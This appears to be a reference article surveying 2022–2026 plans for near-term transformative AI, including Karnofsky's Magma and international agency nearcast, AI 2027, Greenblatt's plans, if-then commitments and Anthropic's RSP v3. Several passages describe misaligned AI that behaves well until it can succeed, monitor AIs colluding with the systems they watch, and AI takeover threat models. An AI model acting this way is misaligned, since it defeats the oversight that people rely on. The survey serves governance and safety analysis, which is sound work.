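# International AI Agencies and Government Actors in Plans for Near-Term Transformative AI, 2022–2026

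## Nearcasts, the deployment problem and the actors a plan assumes

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence powerful enough to change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. Since 2022, a number of researchers have written about what companies, governments and international bodies should do, or probably would do, if it arrived within a few years. They differ on who makes the main decisions. In a series of posts from 2022, Holden Karnofsky wrote about a leading AI company working with an imagined international agency that monitors AI projects and acts against dangerous ones. Many of the plans and scenarios that others wrote between 2024 and 2026 give states the main role, whether through a national AI project, a committee of officials and executives, a security agency or an agreement between governments.

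Karnofsky thought that advanced AI might make this the most important century in human history, but he found it hard to name actions that would help. He faced this problem partly as a funder, because he helped run Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation. An action that looks useful on one theory of how AI will develop can look harmful on another. For example, someone who mainly fears that developers will lose control of their systems will want everyone to slow down, while someone who mainly fears that the wrong country or company will build advanced AI first may want careful developers to hurry. Choosing between these depends partly on how serious the threat is from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend), which is very hard to judge for a technology that may be decades away.

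### Nearcasting

Karnofsky assumed a date for transformative AI instead of guessing one. His *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?* (2022) describes a nearcast as an attempt to answer the main strategic questions about transformative AI on the assumption that the key events happen very soon, or in a world otherwise very similar to today's. The word plays on "nowcasting". His example of a nowcast is the website FiveThirtyEight's model for estimating who would win an election if people voted today, which is easier to estimate than who will win on election day.

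Karnofsky gave several reasons for nearcasting and called them all speculative. A nearcast gives analysts a starting point. Once they know what would help if transformative AI arrived in today's world, they can ask which differences between today's world and the real future would change the answer. Nearcasting also directs attention to early arrival, which would leave people the least time to think once events begin. And analysts can repeat the exercise every few years and see how their conclusions change. Karnofsky would not call this a good feedback loop, but he noted that AI strategy has hardly any others.

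Karnofsky conceded much of the objection that people reason badly about hypothetical futures. He expected any nearcast to look silly in places with hindsight, and he ranked the method far below good natural science. But he argued that futurism's poor reputation rests on thin evidence, since past futurists seldom used practices that forecasters now recommend, such as giving numerical probabilities. He also thought that some features of the future are predictable even when the details are not. For example, one can expect average global temperatures to rise over the coming decades without knowing whether it will rain on a given day next week.

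That last defence works better for the technology than for the institutions around it. Whether a competent agency exists at the right moment, and whether governments listen to it, depends on elections, personalities and accidents, which seem harder to predict than general trends. A nearcast that includes an institution therefore has to assume that it will exist.

### Magma and its window

The company in Karnofsky's nearcast is Magma. He took the name and most of the background assumptions from his colleague Ajeya Cotra's analysis of how AI systems might take over. Magma's leaders have good reason to think that within a year they can build transformative AI, meaning systems that together could automate most scientific and technological research. They would use methods like those of 2022. People give a model a very wide range of tasks and approve or disapprove of what it does, and over many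 repetitions the model becomes very good at earning approval. Nobody can say much about what goes on inside it. AI already has many new commercial uses in this world, but economic growth has not become "explosive", by which Karnofsky means above 30% a year, roughly ten times the present rate.

Magma also has more than six months but less than two years to take special safety measures before there is much chance of anyone else deploying transformative AI. This could be because Magma has more money, better algorithms or better staff than its competitors, or because its closest competitors are about as cautious as it is. This window is the size of Magma's lead, and the scenario itself could last for years if Magma keeps that lead.

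This assumption strongly affects how cautious Magma can be. With no window, Magma would have little reason to delay, because a competitor would deploy a similar system in its place, while an unlimited window would let it wait until its tests satisfied everybody. Karnofsky chose a range in which caution is possible but has a downside.

Karnofsky acknowledged that assuming transformative AI is a year away, in a world that still looks much as it does now, implies an unrealistically abrupt change. He expected the real transition to be fast by most people's standards, but not quite that fast. He kept the assumption because a short period with a few large decisions is easier to picture than a long one with hundreds of small ones.

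### Action risk, inaction risk and the deployment problem

Magma could cause a catastrophe by going ahead or fail to prevent one by holding back. Karnofsky calls the danger from Magma's own systems "action risk". If the company trains extremely powerful AI and sets it to making money or curing cancer, training may have given the systems a goal that nobody intended, and they would disempower people in pursuit of it once they found a way. For the nearcast, Karnofsky assumes that the default training method leads to this outcome and that the problem is hard to detect. If Magma punishes bad behaviour and trusts its systems when the behaviour stops, it may only have taught them to wait until they can succeed.

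Inaction risk is the danger that comes from restraint. If Magma's leaders decide that a system is too dangerous to build, someone else may build it, and that developer is quite likely to be less careful. Karnofsky therefore describes Magma's overall aim as reducing the odds that less cautious actors cause a catastrophe, while avoiding causing one itself.

Magma can learn about action risk by testing its own models, however imperfectly, but it has to guess at inaction risk, which depends on how far rivals have got and how careful they are. Inaction risk is also the more convenient one to believe in, since any company that wants to go faster can point to somebody worse behind it. Karnofsky discussed whether a company should ever deploy a system that might be catastrophically misaligned because others were about to deploy something worse. He wanted a high bar for this, because people naturally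 lean towards thinking the world is better off if they act first.

Together, these risks create the deployment problem, which is how and when to build and deploy powerful AI while unsure how safe it is and how close others are to building it. Karnofsky compared it to a race through a minefield in which every runner wants to be ahead and a single mine could endanger them all. The alignment problem is the narrower one of making an AI system pursue what people intend. Magma could align its own model well and still see a rival release an unsafe one, or get a binding promise from every rival to wait and still not know how to make its own model safe. The two problems affect each other, because a company that shares good alignment methods makes its competitors' systems less dangerous, and an agreement to wait gives researchers more time to work on alignment.

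If Magma builds systems that are powerful and reasonably safe, Karnofsky sees several ways to use them against inaction risk. The systems could find and patch security holes before misaligned systems exploit them. They could also do alignment research, which Magma could share with competitors, and help design monitoring that catches risky projects while protecting privacy and trade secrets as far as possible. The most forceful use is to help enforce rules on AI developers around the world, for instance by detecting violations or through military applications. Karnofsky writes that Magma would need to work with a suitable government or multilateral body to do this, ideally one that already had a regulatory framework. A plan for Magma therefore soon needs a second actor, because a company can patch software by itself but has no authority to stop a competitor, least of all one in another country.

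### Four questions for any actor

Writers have proposed bodies for this second role ranging from nonprofits to national security agencies. It is hard to tell from a name such as "agency" or "committee" what a body could do, so it helps to ask the same four questions of each. Applying them to Magma shows how they work.

- What can it see? Much of the deployment problem is ignorance, about how safe a system is and how close the others are. Magma sees how its own models behave in tests, and little of what happens inside them. It can only estimate its rivals' progress.
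- What can it decide? Some bodies settle whether a company may train or release a model, and others advise the people who settle it. Magma decides when to train, how long to test and whether to deploy, within the limits of its window.
- Whom can it compel? Magma can give orders to its own staff. With everyone else it has to bargain or persuade: it can offer rivals a deal or a merger, publish evidence of danger, or lobby a government.
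- Who can check it? This means someone who can find out what the body is doing and stop or correct it. Karnofsky does not need such a person for Magma, because he assumes that the company in fact does what it can for a good long-run outcome. Without that assumption the scenario leaves a firm with dangerous technology and nobody in particular watching it.

An actor that knows what AI projects are doing doesn't always have power over them. An inspectorate might see every large AI project in the world but be unable to halt one, while a president might be able to halt a project at once but understand very little of what goes on in it. Checks on a body matter more as its power to decide and compel grows, because a body strong enough to shut down any dangerous developer could also do great harm under bad leadership or on bad information.

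### Analyses, forecasts and plans

Texts about near-term transformative AI come in at least three kinds, and writers use overlapping terms for them. A reader has to know which kind a text is before asking what its author thinks of an actor that appears in it.

A nearcast is an analysis of what would be wise if certain assumptions held. Karnofsky writes about a single hypothetical company, Magma, only for convenience, and remarks that he would say largely the same about others. He is not predicting that one company will lead or arguing that one should, so the fact that no Magma has appeared is not an objection to his nearcast. The relevant questions are whether the advice follows from the assumptions and whether it still holds when they change.

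*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario, meaning a forecast written as a story. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his four co-authors started from the present day and repeatedly asked what would happen next, discarding the result and starting over many times. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a crisis in assigned roles, and on comments from more than 100 readers. Their stated aim is predictive accuracy, and they say the scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation". In a note added in November 2025, they explain that 2027 was their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence when they published, but that their median estimates were somewhat later.

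Not every scenario is a forecast, though. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the European think tank CFG, presents scenarios chosen partly because they were varied and thought-provoking, so that policymakers could test a policy against several futures and see where it failed. A government body might appear in one of these scenarios simply to test a policy.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's nonprofit, published *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A". It is a detailed story, like the group's earlier forecast, but the group describes it as a recommendation that is plausible enough to aim for, not a prediction. In the story, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses the phrase "wish list", and Semafor likewise reported that the group had moved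 from prediction to advocacy.

A plan still depends on some forecasting, because its author has to suppose that the actors could be brought to play their parts. In a comment under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader objected that the plan seems to assume that by 2028 political leaders will see AI much as the AI safety community does, and that it leaves out the possibility of the US government taking over the companies. One comment is not evidence of what politicians will do, but the plan's assumptions about government are the right ones to question, since a reader can agree entirely with a recommendation and still doubt that anyone in office would follow it.

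Readers who confuse a forecast with a plan can mistake predicted actors for recommended ones. The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*, for example, is part of a forecast. In October 2027 of the story, a whistleblower leaks a memo warning that the leading company's most advanced AI may be working against its makers. The public is furious. The White House, fearing both the AI and the company's growing power, expands an existing contract to set up a joint committee of company leaders and government officials. A reader who wants more public control of AI might take this for a proposal, particularly as the story also has an ending called "slowdown" in which things go better.

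The committee in AI 2027 reflects how Kokotajlo and his co-authors expected a frightened White House to behave, and the text rules out reading it as a recommendation. The committee forms before the story splits, so it is part of the path to the "race" ending as well. The story also includes events that are clearly not advice, such as Chinese spies stealing the company's model. Kokotajlo and his co-authors based the race ending on what seemed most plausible to them, and the slowdown ending on what they thought most likely to leave humans in control, starting from the same bad position. In a note at the split, they say that they do not endorse many of the choices in either branch. They do endorse slowing down over racing, but they say that their actual policy recommendations, which they meant to set out in later work, would be quite different from what the story depicts.

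## The international agency in the 2022 analysis

Karnofsky's analysis imagines an International AI Agency (IAIA) that works with Magma. He named it after the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities around the world. The IAIA tracks AI projects, censures or shuts down dangerous ones, and does other jobs that suit a central, neutral body better than an AI company.

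Karnofsky left the IAIA's legal form open. It could be anything from a private nonprofit, which can monitor companies only with their permission and help, to an international agency backed by a treaty. Much of the analysis covers both, so "monitoring" can mean a visit a company has invited or one it cannot legally refuse.

Most of the time, though, Karnofsky pictures a flexible agency, without rules specifying what it may or must do when a particular event happens. Its main tool is informal legitimacy, which means that it has attracted top experts, argues its recommendations well, and people commonly think governments should follow those recommendations by default. Official recognition could add to this legitimacy. For example, the US Congress could authorise the president in advance to act on a formal IAIA recommendation.

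### The agency's work in three phases

Karnofsky divides the nearcast into three phases with fuzzy boundaries. In phase 1, nobody has AI that is both transformative and safe, although Magma is close. Phase 2 begins when Magma has powerful systems it can reasonably trust, while less careful developers could still release dangerous ones. In phase 3, the risk from misaligned AI has become very low worldwide. Karnofsky avoids saying that somebody "solves" alignment between phases 1 and 2 because he expects a series of alignment problems, and a company that has made one system safe may not know how to make the next one safe.

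The agency's main job in phase 1 is monitoring. Ideally it would know the state of every major AI project, how close each one is to something dangerous, and what safety testing is under way. It would also have to watch for AI that merely speeds up AI research, since this could soon lead to transformative AI. Karnofsky expects monitoring to face major political, logistical and technical obstacles but does not discuss them, so he largely assumes the agency can do it, and the agency's other work depends on this ability.

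When a company's safety measures fall short, the agency can reason with it, criticise it publicly or recommend that a government penalise it or close it down. An agency with regulatory powers could order the penalty or closure itself. The agency can also reward companies with its endorsement, which could help them hire the best researchers and might give them priority with firms that rent out computing power. It can also broker deals between rivals. Karnofsky speculates about AI chips that let outsiders monitor how much a company is using them, or even switch them off. Rivals could give each other access to these controls, somewhat as members of the Treaty on Open Skies let each other fly unarmed surveillance planes over their territory.

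The IAIA also spreads the evidence Magma publishes about how dangerous AI is and which alignment methods work. It runs training, collects safety lessons from many companies, and presses companies to protect their models from theft and be selective about which information they share. Karnofsky remarks that one could think of all this as getting other AI projects to act like Magma.

In phase 2, Magma's safe systems give the agency new tools. It can now raise its safety requirements as methods improve. Once a company's system reaches a certain level of ability, the agency might require it to do at least as well in alignment tests as it would if trained with the best methods yet developed. The agency might also require security audits, including of governments, because AI has become good at finding security holes. With enough authority, it could make organisations accept "monitor AIs", which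 watch for misaligned systems and perhaps obstruct them. Magma's products might go only to states that let inspectors in, which is one of the few incentives in the analysis that works on governments.

AI-assisted enforcement has a weakness that Karnofsky does not discuss at length. If the monitor AIs come from Magma, the agency depends for its monitoring on a company it must also supervise. It must also trust the monitors not to collude with the systems they watch. Eli Lifland and Charlotte Siegmann, who wrote a follow-up to Karnofsky's work on alignment, thought that AI systems would collude more easily if they had similar designs and many ways to communicate. If most developers copy the leader's methods, as the agency encourages them to do with safety techniques, the monitors and the systems they watch may be quite similar.

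In phase 3 the danger comes mainly from people who misuse AI that does what they want. Several actors might make credible attempts to dominate the world permanently. Karnofsky suggests that an IAIA whose mandate extends this far could try to broker an enforceable settlement, perhaps with different governments in charge of different parts of the world. This is a much bigger task than inspecting companies, and it's not clear that a reputation for technical expertise would help much. If governments instead keep respecting each other's borders, as they mostly do today, he gives the agency no particular job.

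### Why the agency plays a supporting role

Karnofsky sometimes describes Magma in more detail because the IAIA is more speculative and unlike any actor that exists today. The scenario also depends more on Magma, which builds the safe systems that start phase 2, develops the alignment methods that the agency turns into requirements, and supplies much of the technology for enforcement. Magma could still align its own models, make deals with competitors and sell security software if the IAIA didn't exist, but the IAIA would have inspectors and no safe AI to offer without Magma or a company like it. The agency mainly adds neutrality, since a rival might show the agency's inspectors plans that it would never show Magma.

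Karnofsky assumes that the IAIA, like Magma, behaves well and that the two trust each other. He calls this setup relatively rosy and chose it because it brings out the largest number of possible strategies. If they trusted each other less, he writes, Magma might stick to steps that don't require the agency's cooperation, and the agency might treat Magma as an adversary.

As with Magma, the assumption leaves open who could check the agency. Nobody in the scenario can dismiss or overrule the IAIA's leaders, even if the agency has the power to close companies. Assuming good intentions also hides a conflict of interest. Magma gains commercially whenever the agency is strict with Magma's competitors, so a selfish market leader would support a strong IAIA as much as a responsible one would.

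### Drastic measures

Karnofsky describes several ways gentler methods could fail. Alignment techniques might stop working as systems become more capable. Dangerous AI might do catastrophic damage even if safe AI has several times its resources. Or careless developers might invest more and pull ahead. In any of these cases, Magma or the IAIA might conclude that somebody has to suppress dangerous AI worldwide.

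The agency would then recommend that governments suppress the development or deployment of AI or, if it had the authority, authorise or order them to do so. Karnofsky compares this with past government action against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and against the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that damage the ozone layer. Governments could use means such as cyberattacks and a credible threat of military intervention. Magma might call for the same measures, though presumably with less influence than an effective IAIA.

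In all of these cases, states do the suppressing, because the IAIA has no police or army and depends on governments to enforce its orders, even when a treaty backs it. Approaching governments could also backfire, since a president who hears that AI will soon be powerful enough to threaten the world may decide to deploy the most advanced systems before a rival does. Karnofsky therefore wanted whoever approaches the key governments to already have strong relationships with them and a good sense of how they would react.

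### Could informal legitimacy be enough?

If states hold all the force, a great deal depends on whether they listen. Karnofsky mostly assumes that they do, and does not set out an argument for it. The argument that he would need has four premises:

1. The agency attracts the best experts.
2. Their expertise makes its advice sound.
3. Governments can see that the advice is sound.
4. Governments act on it in time.

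AI companies make it harder for a nonprofit to attract the best experts, because they can pay more and have the most advanced models for researchers to work on. Still, an independent body can build expertise. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, is probably the closest to the nonprofit version of the IAIA. In the comments on Karnofsky's 2026 post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recognised about half of METR's staff as people who had been around AI safety for four to eight years. Another, who hires for METR, described it as an expert organisation with few conflicts of interest that could advise the world and act as a counterbalance to the companies. So this premise seems plausible, at least for a small organisation.

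Good experts can still give bad advice if they have too little information or the science is weak. In Karnofsky's scenario, a misaligned system may behave well until misbehaving would succeed, so inspectors could run every available test and still wrongly approve it. Experts also disagree about how likely this is. An agency that hired excellent people from both sides might be unable to recommend anything definite when a government asks for advice.

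It may be even harder for governments to recognise sound advice. People trust a weather service because they can compare its forecasts with the weather every day, but the IAIA would be warning about a catastrophe that has never happened. If a government acted on the warning and nothing went wrong, nobody could be sure the action had been necessary. Companies would hire their own experts to dispute the agency's findings. A foreign government might also suspect that an agency working closely with Magma is serving Magma's home country.

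Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol to phase them out. Scientific advice succeeded in this case, but it took thirteen years, and Magma's window is less than two. Advance authorisation from Congress would save time, but it would also turn informal influence into a legal arrangement, and it would cover only one country.

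The premises are less likely to hold together than any one of them is to hold alone. For illustration, if each of the four had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, all four would hold about 41% of the time. An agency could improve its odds by starting early, because governments that have found its advice useful on small matters may trust it on a large one. But even then, informal legitimacy works best on governments that already want to be careful, so the IAIA would have the least influence over less cautious governments, which it most needs to persuade.

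### A company that refuses monitoring

If a rich company close behind Magma refuses all monitoring and the IAIA is a nonprofit, the agency has to estimate the company's progress from public information, leaks and chip purchases. It can announce the refusal and withhold its endorsement, and the company may lose some staff and customers as a result. But a company that owns its data centres does not depend on firms that rent out computing power, and investors might take the refusal as a sign that it is about to win. The IAIA's remaining option is to ask the company's government to step in. That government can send inspectors with legal powers the next day if it trusts the agency, but the company will remain unmonitored if the government regards it as a national champion.

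If a treaty gives the IAIA's inspectors a right of entry, refusing them is itself a breach, so the agency no longer has to prove that the company is doing something dangerous before it can complain. If the company's home state has joined the treaty and means to honour it, the state compels the company to let the inspectors in. The treaty helps most in this case because officials don't first have to debate whether the agency is right.

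The treaty helps much less if the home state protects the company or never joined. The agency can then report the breach to other governments, which have to decide whether to impose sanctions, launch a cyberattack or threaten force. They might have taken the same steps on a nonprofit's advice. A treaty gives the agency better information and other states a clearer justification for acting, but it doesn't provide a safe way to coerce a powerful country.

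### The IAIA and the IAEA

The agency's namesake has faced this problem for decades. The table compares that namesake with both versions of the IAIA. Karnofsky did not design the treaty-backed version in detail, so its column contains only what his description implies.

| | IAIA as a nonprofit | IAIA with a treaty | IAEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding authority | Private founders | An agreement between states | A statute in force since 1957, and safeguards duties under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 |
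| Inspections | With the company's consent | By legal right, in states that join | By agreement with each state, with wider access where the state has accepted an Additional Protocol |
| What inspectors count | Whatever companies disclose | Not specified | Nuclear material, by weight |
| After a breach | Publicity, loss of endorsement, advice to governments | Recommendations or orders that states enforce | The board can report the state to the UN Security Council |

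The IAEA monitors nuclear material, which is much easier to count. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly the amount from which a state might make a bomb. Inspectors can weigh material, seal containers and compare the totals with a state's records. They could count AI chips in a similar way, but a chip count doesn't show whether a model is misaligned or how well its developer has tested it. A thief can also copy a finished model without removing the original.

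The IAEA has missed secret weapons work even though nuclear material can be measured. In the 1980s, its inspectors regularly visited the sites Iraq had declared while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside them. The programme's scale emerged only after the Gulf War of 1991. The IAEA then drew up the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access, but each state decides whether to accept it. An IAIA that visits only the projects companies declare would have the same weakness, and its six months to two years would leave little time to correct it.

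The IAEA cannot punish a state by force either. Its board reported North Korea to the Security Council in 1993, and North Korea later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. The first UN sanctions on Iran came in December 2006, more than four years after its secret enrichment plant was exposed in August 2002. The five permanent members of the Security Council can also veto any action against themselves. This would be a serious defect in an AI agency built on the same model, since the United States and China, which have the leading AI companies, are both permanent members.

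The IAEA has one safeguard that Karnofsky's agency lacks. Member states sit on its board and can check its inspectors' work by questioning their findings. But this means a finding may have to overcome objections from governments with an interest in the result.

### Lifland and Siegmann's follow-up

Lifland and Siegmann gave the IAIA no role, partly because their follow-up concerned Karnofsky's alignment nearcast, where the agency does not appear. But when they extended Magma's plan to other companies, they relied on agreements between the companies themselves.

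Karnofsky's Magma tries to align its own AI, prevent or defend against dangerous AI from others, and then deploy its system. Lifland and Siegmann proposed that Magma should also help other careful companies align their systems, and sign agreements with them to deploy whichever company's system turns out to be most aligned. They argued that alignment is a matter of degree and depends partly on luck, so the company that works hardest on safety will not always have the safest system. Magma might also use its test results to persuade policymakers to regulate.

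They illustrated this with a deliberately simple model. Company 1 puts 1 unit of resources into alignment and company 2 puts in 0.75. Each company's alignment level is equally likely to fall anywhere within 0.5 of its resources, so between 0.5 and 1.5 for company 1 and between 0.25 and 1.25 for company 2. The value of the future is the square of the alignment level of the AI that shapes it. Company 2's system would produce an average value of about 0.65. Company 1 then runs a test that halves its uncertainty about its own system. If the narrower range is centred below about 0.8, company 1 should prefer company 2's system, and this happens about 30% of the time.

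Lifland and Siegmann chose the numbers for illustration, and the idea does not depend on their exact values. It does require somebody to compare the two companies' tests, and neither company is a neutral judge of its own product. The IAIA would be well suited to make the comparison, and Lifland and Siegmann did not say who else would do it. They guessed very roughly that helping other companies and writing the agreements could take 1 to 36 months even in the most favourable scenarios, which could use up Magma's whole window.

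Given the assumptions of the nearcast, Lifland put the chance that Magma avoids an existential catastrophe from AI at 25% (range 10–50%), and Siegmann put it at 56% (range 42–78%). Each range is where they thought their own estimate would probably end up after a few months of full-time work on the question, so both expected that they might change their minds a great deal.

Lifland reached his 25% by adding up the chances of four routes to an AI that fully shares human values. He gave 10% to unforeseen theoretical insights and 5% to each of three research approaches that already exist in some form. He doubted that Magma could keep misalignment risk low for more than a few years without such a solution, because he thought attackers using AI would probably have an advantage over defenders. This would be a problem for the IAIA, which needs phase 2 to last long enough for its monitoring to work.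 Siegmann started from a 10–60% chance that AI would do what its makers intend by default, and added the chance that Magma could fix the problem with help from AI assistants.

Neither calculation has a separate term for governments or for an international monitor. Lifland and Siegmann both expected extra effort to change the odds only a little. Lifland estimated that if half of the people working on AI risk, weighted by talent, disappeared, the risk would rise by an amount equal to 3% of the chance of success. Siegmann estimated 0.4%. Lifland's reason for expecting a small change was that success depends mostly on how hard alignment turns out to be.

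Their questions for further research included how Magma's strategy should change if Magma were a government. They also suspected that a window of six months to two years might be unlikely. Companies could perhaps cooperate if they had longer, but would compete and spy on each other if they had less time. If that window was unlikely, Karnofsky had placed his agency in a rather narrow set of circumstances.

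### From an agency to standards

Karnofsky soon relied less on the agency. In a shorter version of the deployment analysis for general readers, he wrote about state-led monitoring and did not mention the IAIA. In 2023 he published *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, which has four parts: alignment research, information security, a successful but careful AI company, and "standards and monitoring". The last part includes much of the IAIA's role but starts with something the companies could do by themselves.

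The starting point is a rough, voluntary standard. If an AI system seemed able to copy itself and survive without human help, a company could not deploy it or train much larger systems until outside specialists had tested its security and the company had publicly explained why it believed the system was aligned. Several leading companies sign up. Those that refuse get a worse reputation and have more trouble attracting staff and customers, so more of them join, as Karnofsky thought had happened with commitments on farm animal welfare. He conceded that companies could game such a standard, for instance by choosing a lenient auditor, but thought it would still make careless development more inconvenient.

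If this goes well, a profession of auditors and test designers grows up around the standard. Governments that want to regulate AI then hire these people, copy their methods, and give official auditors wide discretion to declare a system unsafe. Finally, the United States or other governments enforce the standard abroad, using anything from threats of sanctions to cyberwarfare. Karnofsky thought people were too quick to dismiss international standards on the grounds that treaties are difficult. The United States, he argued, has often imposed its wishes on other countries without a treaty. In *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he described a world in which people stop any AI whose developer refuses to have it measured.

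This answers some of the objections to informal legitimacy. The experts no longer need an international agency to hire them, and governments can judge the methods by how they have worked in practice. But it gives up neutrality. A Chinese company might accept inspectors from a body that its government helped to set up, while American auditors backed by American cyberweapons would look like an attempt to hold China back. Karnofsky also saw a serious risk that standards would slow careful companies and let careless ones overtake them, though the careless ones might struggle to attract talent and customers.

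Holden Karnofsky made the idea more precise in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The paper describes commitments that if an AI model has a certain capability, which he calls a tripwire, certain protections must be in place, and the developer will delay if necessary until they are. Such commitments are close to the fixed rules he had left out of the IAIA in 2022, when he wanted an agency with the judgement to respond to whatever happened. By 2024 he wanted developers and regulators to settle as much as possible beforehand.

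His main example is an AI system that can advise a novice on making a chemical or biological weapon. The novice might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no special expertise. The system crosses the tripwire if its advice gives this person a substantial chance of success, such as more than 10%. The developer may then release the system only if even a determined user could not get such advice from it, and must store it where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the system or even keep it. Tests can't measure the danger directly, because nobody can ask volunteers to release a real weapon. Testers therefore use easier tasks, and the developer acts when the results suggest the tripwire is near.

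People who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive can agree on such a rule, because someone who thinks it is decades away loses little by promising to act when it comes. Karnofsky gave no international agency a central place in the scheme. He suggested that national AI safety institutes could publish non-binding advice on where the tripwires should be, which would again rely on informal legitimacy, but on a smaller scale. He expected companies would ultimately need regulation and probably international coordination, because voluntary promises would not stop them racing for large profits. Until then, a company could include an escape clause in its promise in case a less careful competitor was about to overtake it. In a sequel that December, Karnofsky (2024) noted significant interest in if-then commitments among governments and industry leaders.

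One of the best-known examples was the Responsible Scaling Policy of the AI company Anthropic. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and later led work on the policy's third version. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he explains why he helped METR develop the idea in 2023. One of his hopes was that a company that had publicly named the protections it needed would work hard to have them ready. He wrote that falling short had to be embarrassing for this to work, but the promises did not have to be unbreakable.

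Anthropic (2026) released the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026 and still described the policy as voluntary. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put the required protections in place. Anthropic argued that pausing alone would let less responsible developers take the lead. It also thought the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would trigger expensive measures or a pause. Anthropic kept its existing protections but turned several of its stronger promises into recommendations for the whole industry.

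Some people felt deceived. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, one person reported that Anthropic employees had described the policy more than a dozen times as binding the company to a mast. Karnofsky replied that his own writing had always aimed at regulation and had generally discussed escape clauses. His 2024 article supports him, but it doesn't show what Anthropic's employees told people. Williams and Freund thought the company had given the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it. But they accepted that the collective problem was real, and preferred an honest change to a promise nobody would keep.

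The IAIA would have checked every developer so that no careful company had to stop alone. Under the new policy, Anthropic promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with independent review only in narrow circumstances. The company argued that broader review was not yet feasible because no well-established organisations existed to do it. Williams and Freund answered that Anthropic could help create such organisations, for example by committing in advance to work with them.

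## Political will and plans written for a company

Anthropic's promise to pause might have worked if its competitors had also been ready to stop. Such promises therefore depend heavily on political will, or how much sacrifice and restraint governments and companies will accept to reduce AI risk. Governments could agree to slow AI down if political will were high, but if it were very low, a few employees of one company might be the only people acting on the danger.

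### Greenblatt's five plans

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives a separate plan for each level of political will to address the risk that misaligned AI takes over. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, ordered the plans from the most political will to the least, and added a Plan E for when there is less than Plan D assumes.

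| Greenblatt's plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Invest heavily in safety while AI advances slowly and under control |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | Secure a lead and use it for focused safety work |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | Spend the company's lead on misalignment, then hand over to AI quickly |
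| D | A small team inside a company | No guaranteed delay | Use limited computing power to get safety research out of AI and prepare to hand over |
| E | Almost nobody | None | Try to raise political will |

Plans C and D both lead to a handoff, the point at which people let AI systems take over the work of making later AI safe. Under Plan C, a company six months ahead of its rivals can spend those six months on safety without falling behind. It would have to hand over quickly, and the arrangements might be rough and improvised. The team in Plan D can't count on any delay, because the rest of the company mostly does not cooperate. The team tries to get useful research from the company's AI and to make the handoff at least plausibly safe.

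On this view, the right central actor depends on how much political will there is. The actors also differ greatly in power. Governments in Plan A can compel every developer on their territory, whereas the team in Plan D decides how to use its own share of computing power but cannot compel even its own employer.

Karnofsky's Magma, with a window of six months to two years, has features of both Plan B and Plan C. Like the company in Plan C, it gets its time from its own lead. But Karnofsky's scenario also includes an international agency whose advice governments usually follow, which requires more political will than Plan C assumes.

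Greenblatt's personal estimate of the risk of an AI takeover was 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. The difference is not due only to the plans. A world in which governments agree to a ten-year slowdown would probably also have more competent governments and clearer evidence of danger, and both would lower the risk whatever the plan.

Greenblatt's Plan A is much safer than the others, but he concluded that people should mainly work on Plans C and D. He therefore stressed the role of AI companies' staff and leaders. This makes sense if low political will is much more likely than high. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance of enough political will for Plan A and a 50% chance of only enough for Plan D. Cutting the takeover risk in the Plan D world by one percentage point would then cut the overall risk by half a point. To match that, work on the Plan A world would have to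 cut the risk there by five points, from 7% to 2%.

The letters can cause confusion because the AI Futures Project reused them in *AI 2040* with different meanings. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, lists these in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026). Plan A is still an international slowdown. Plan B is to fight China, sabotaging other projects to gain time. Plan C, "burn the lead", is roughly the story of *AI 2027* with somewhat more awareness of the danger. Plan D is a race to superintelligence, whereas in the earlier scheme it means a small safety team. The project also adds a Plan S, which is to shut everything down.

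### Clymer's plan for a responsible developer

Some plans from 2024 and 2025 still centred on a company. In January 2025 the AI safety researcher Josh Clymer published one for a responsible AI developer, which he also called Magma. His Magma's only objective is to minimise the risk that AI or a group of humans takes over, and it will take dangerous actions if they serve that objective. Clymer assumed that AI better than top human experts was less than three years away. His plan does not directly apply to governments, and it gives no international agency a role like the IAIA's.

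Clymer saw three places where Magma might end up:

- It might build AI researchers that are at least as trustworthy and as wise as its human staff, and let them take over.
- It might help to bring about a long pause that developers coordinate with each other, which he preferred if it was achievable.
- It might "self-destruct", meaning that it slows down alone and lets others overtake it.

Clymer wanted Magma to build more capable systems as fast as it could until AI had about tripled the speed of its software research. During that time, the company could prepare for safety as long as this slowed it by no more than about 5%. He admitted that this sounds reckless, but argued that early systems are not very dangerous, so slowing down gains little at first and more as systems become more capable. Magma would also have much better AI by then to help with safety research. If AI made that research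 ten times faster for eight months, Magma would get more than six years of progress.

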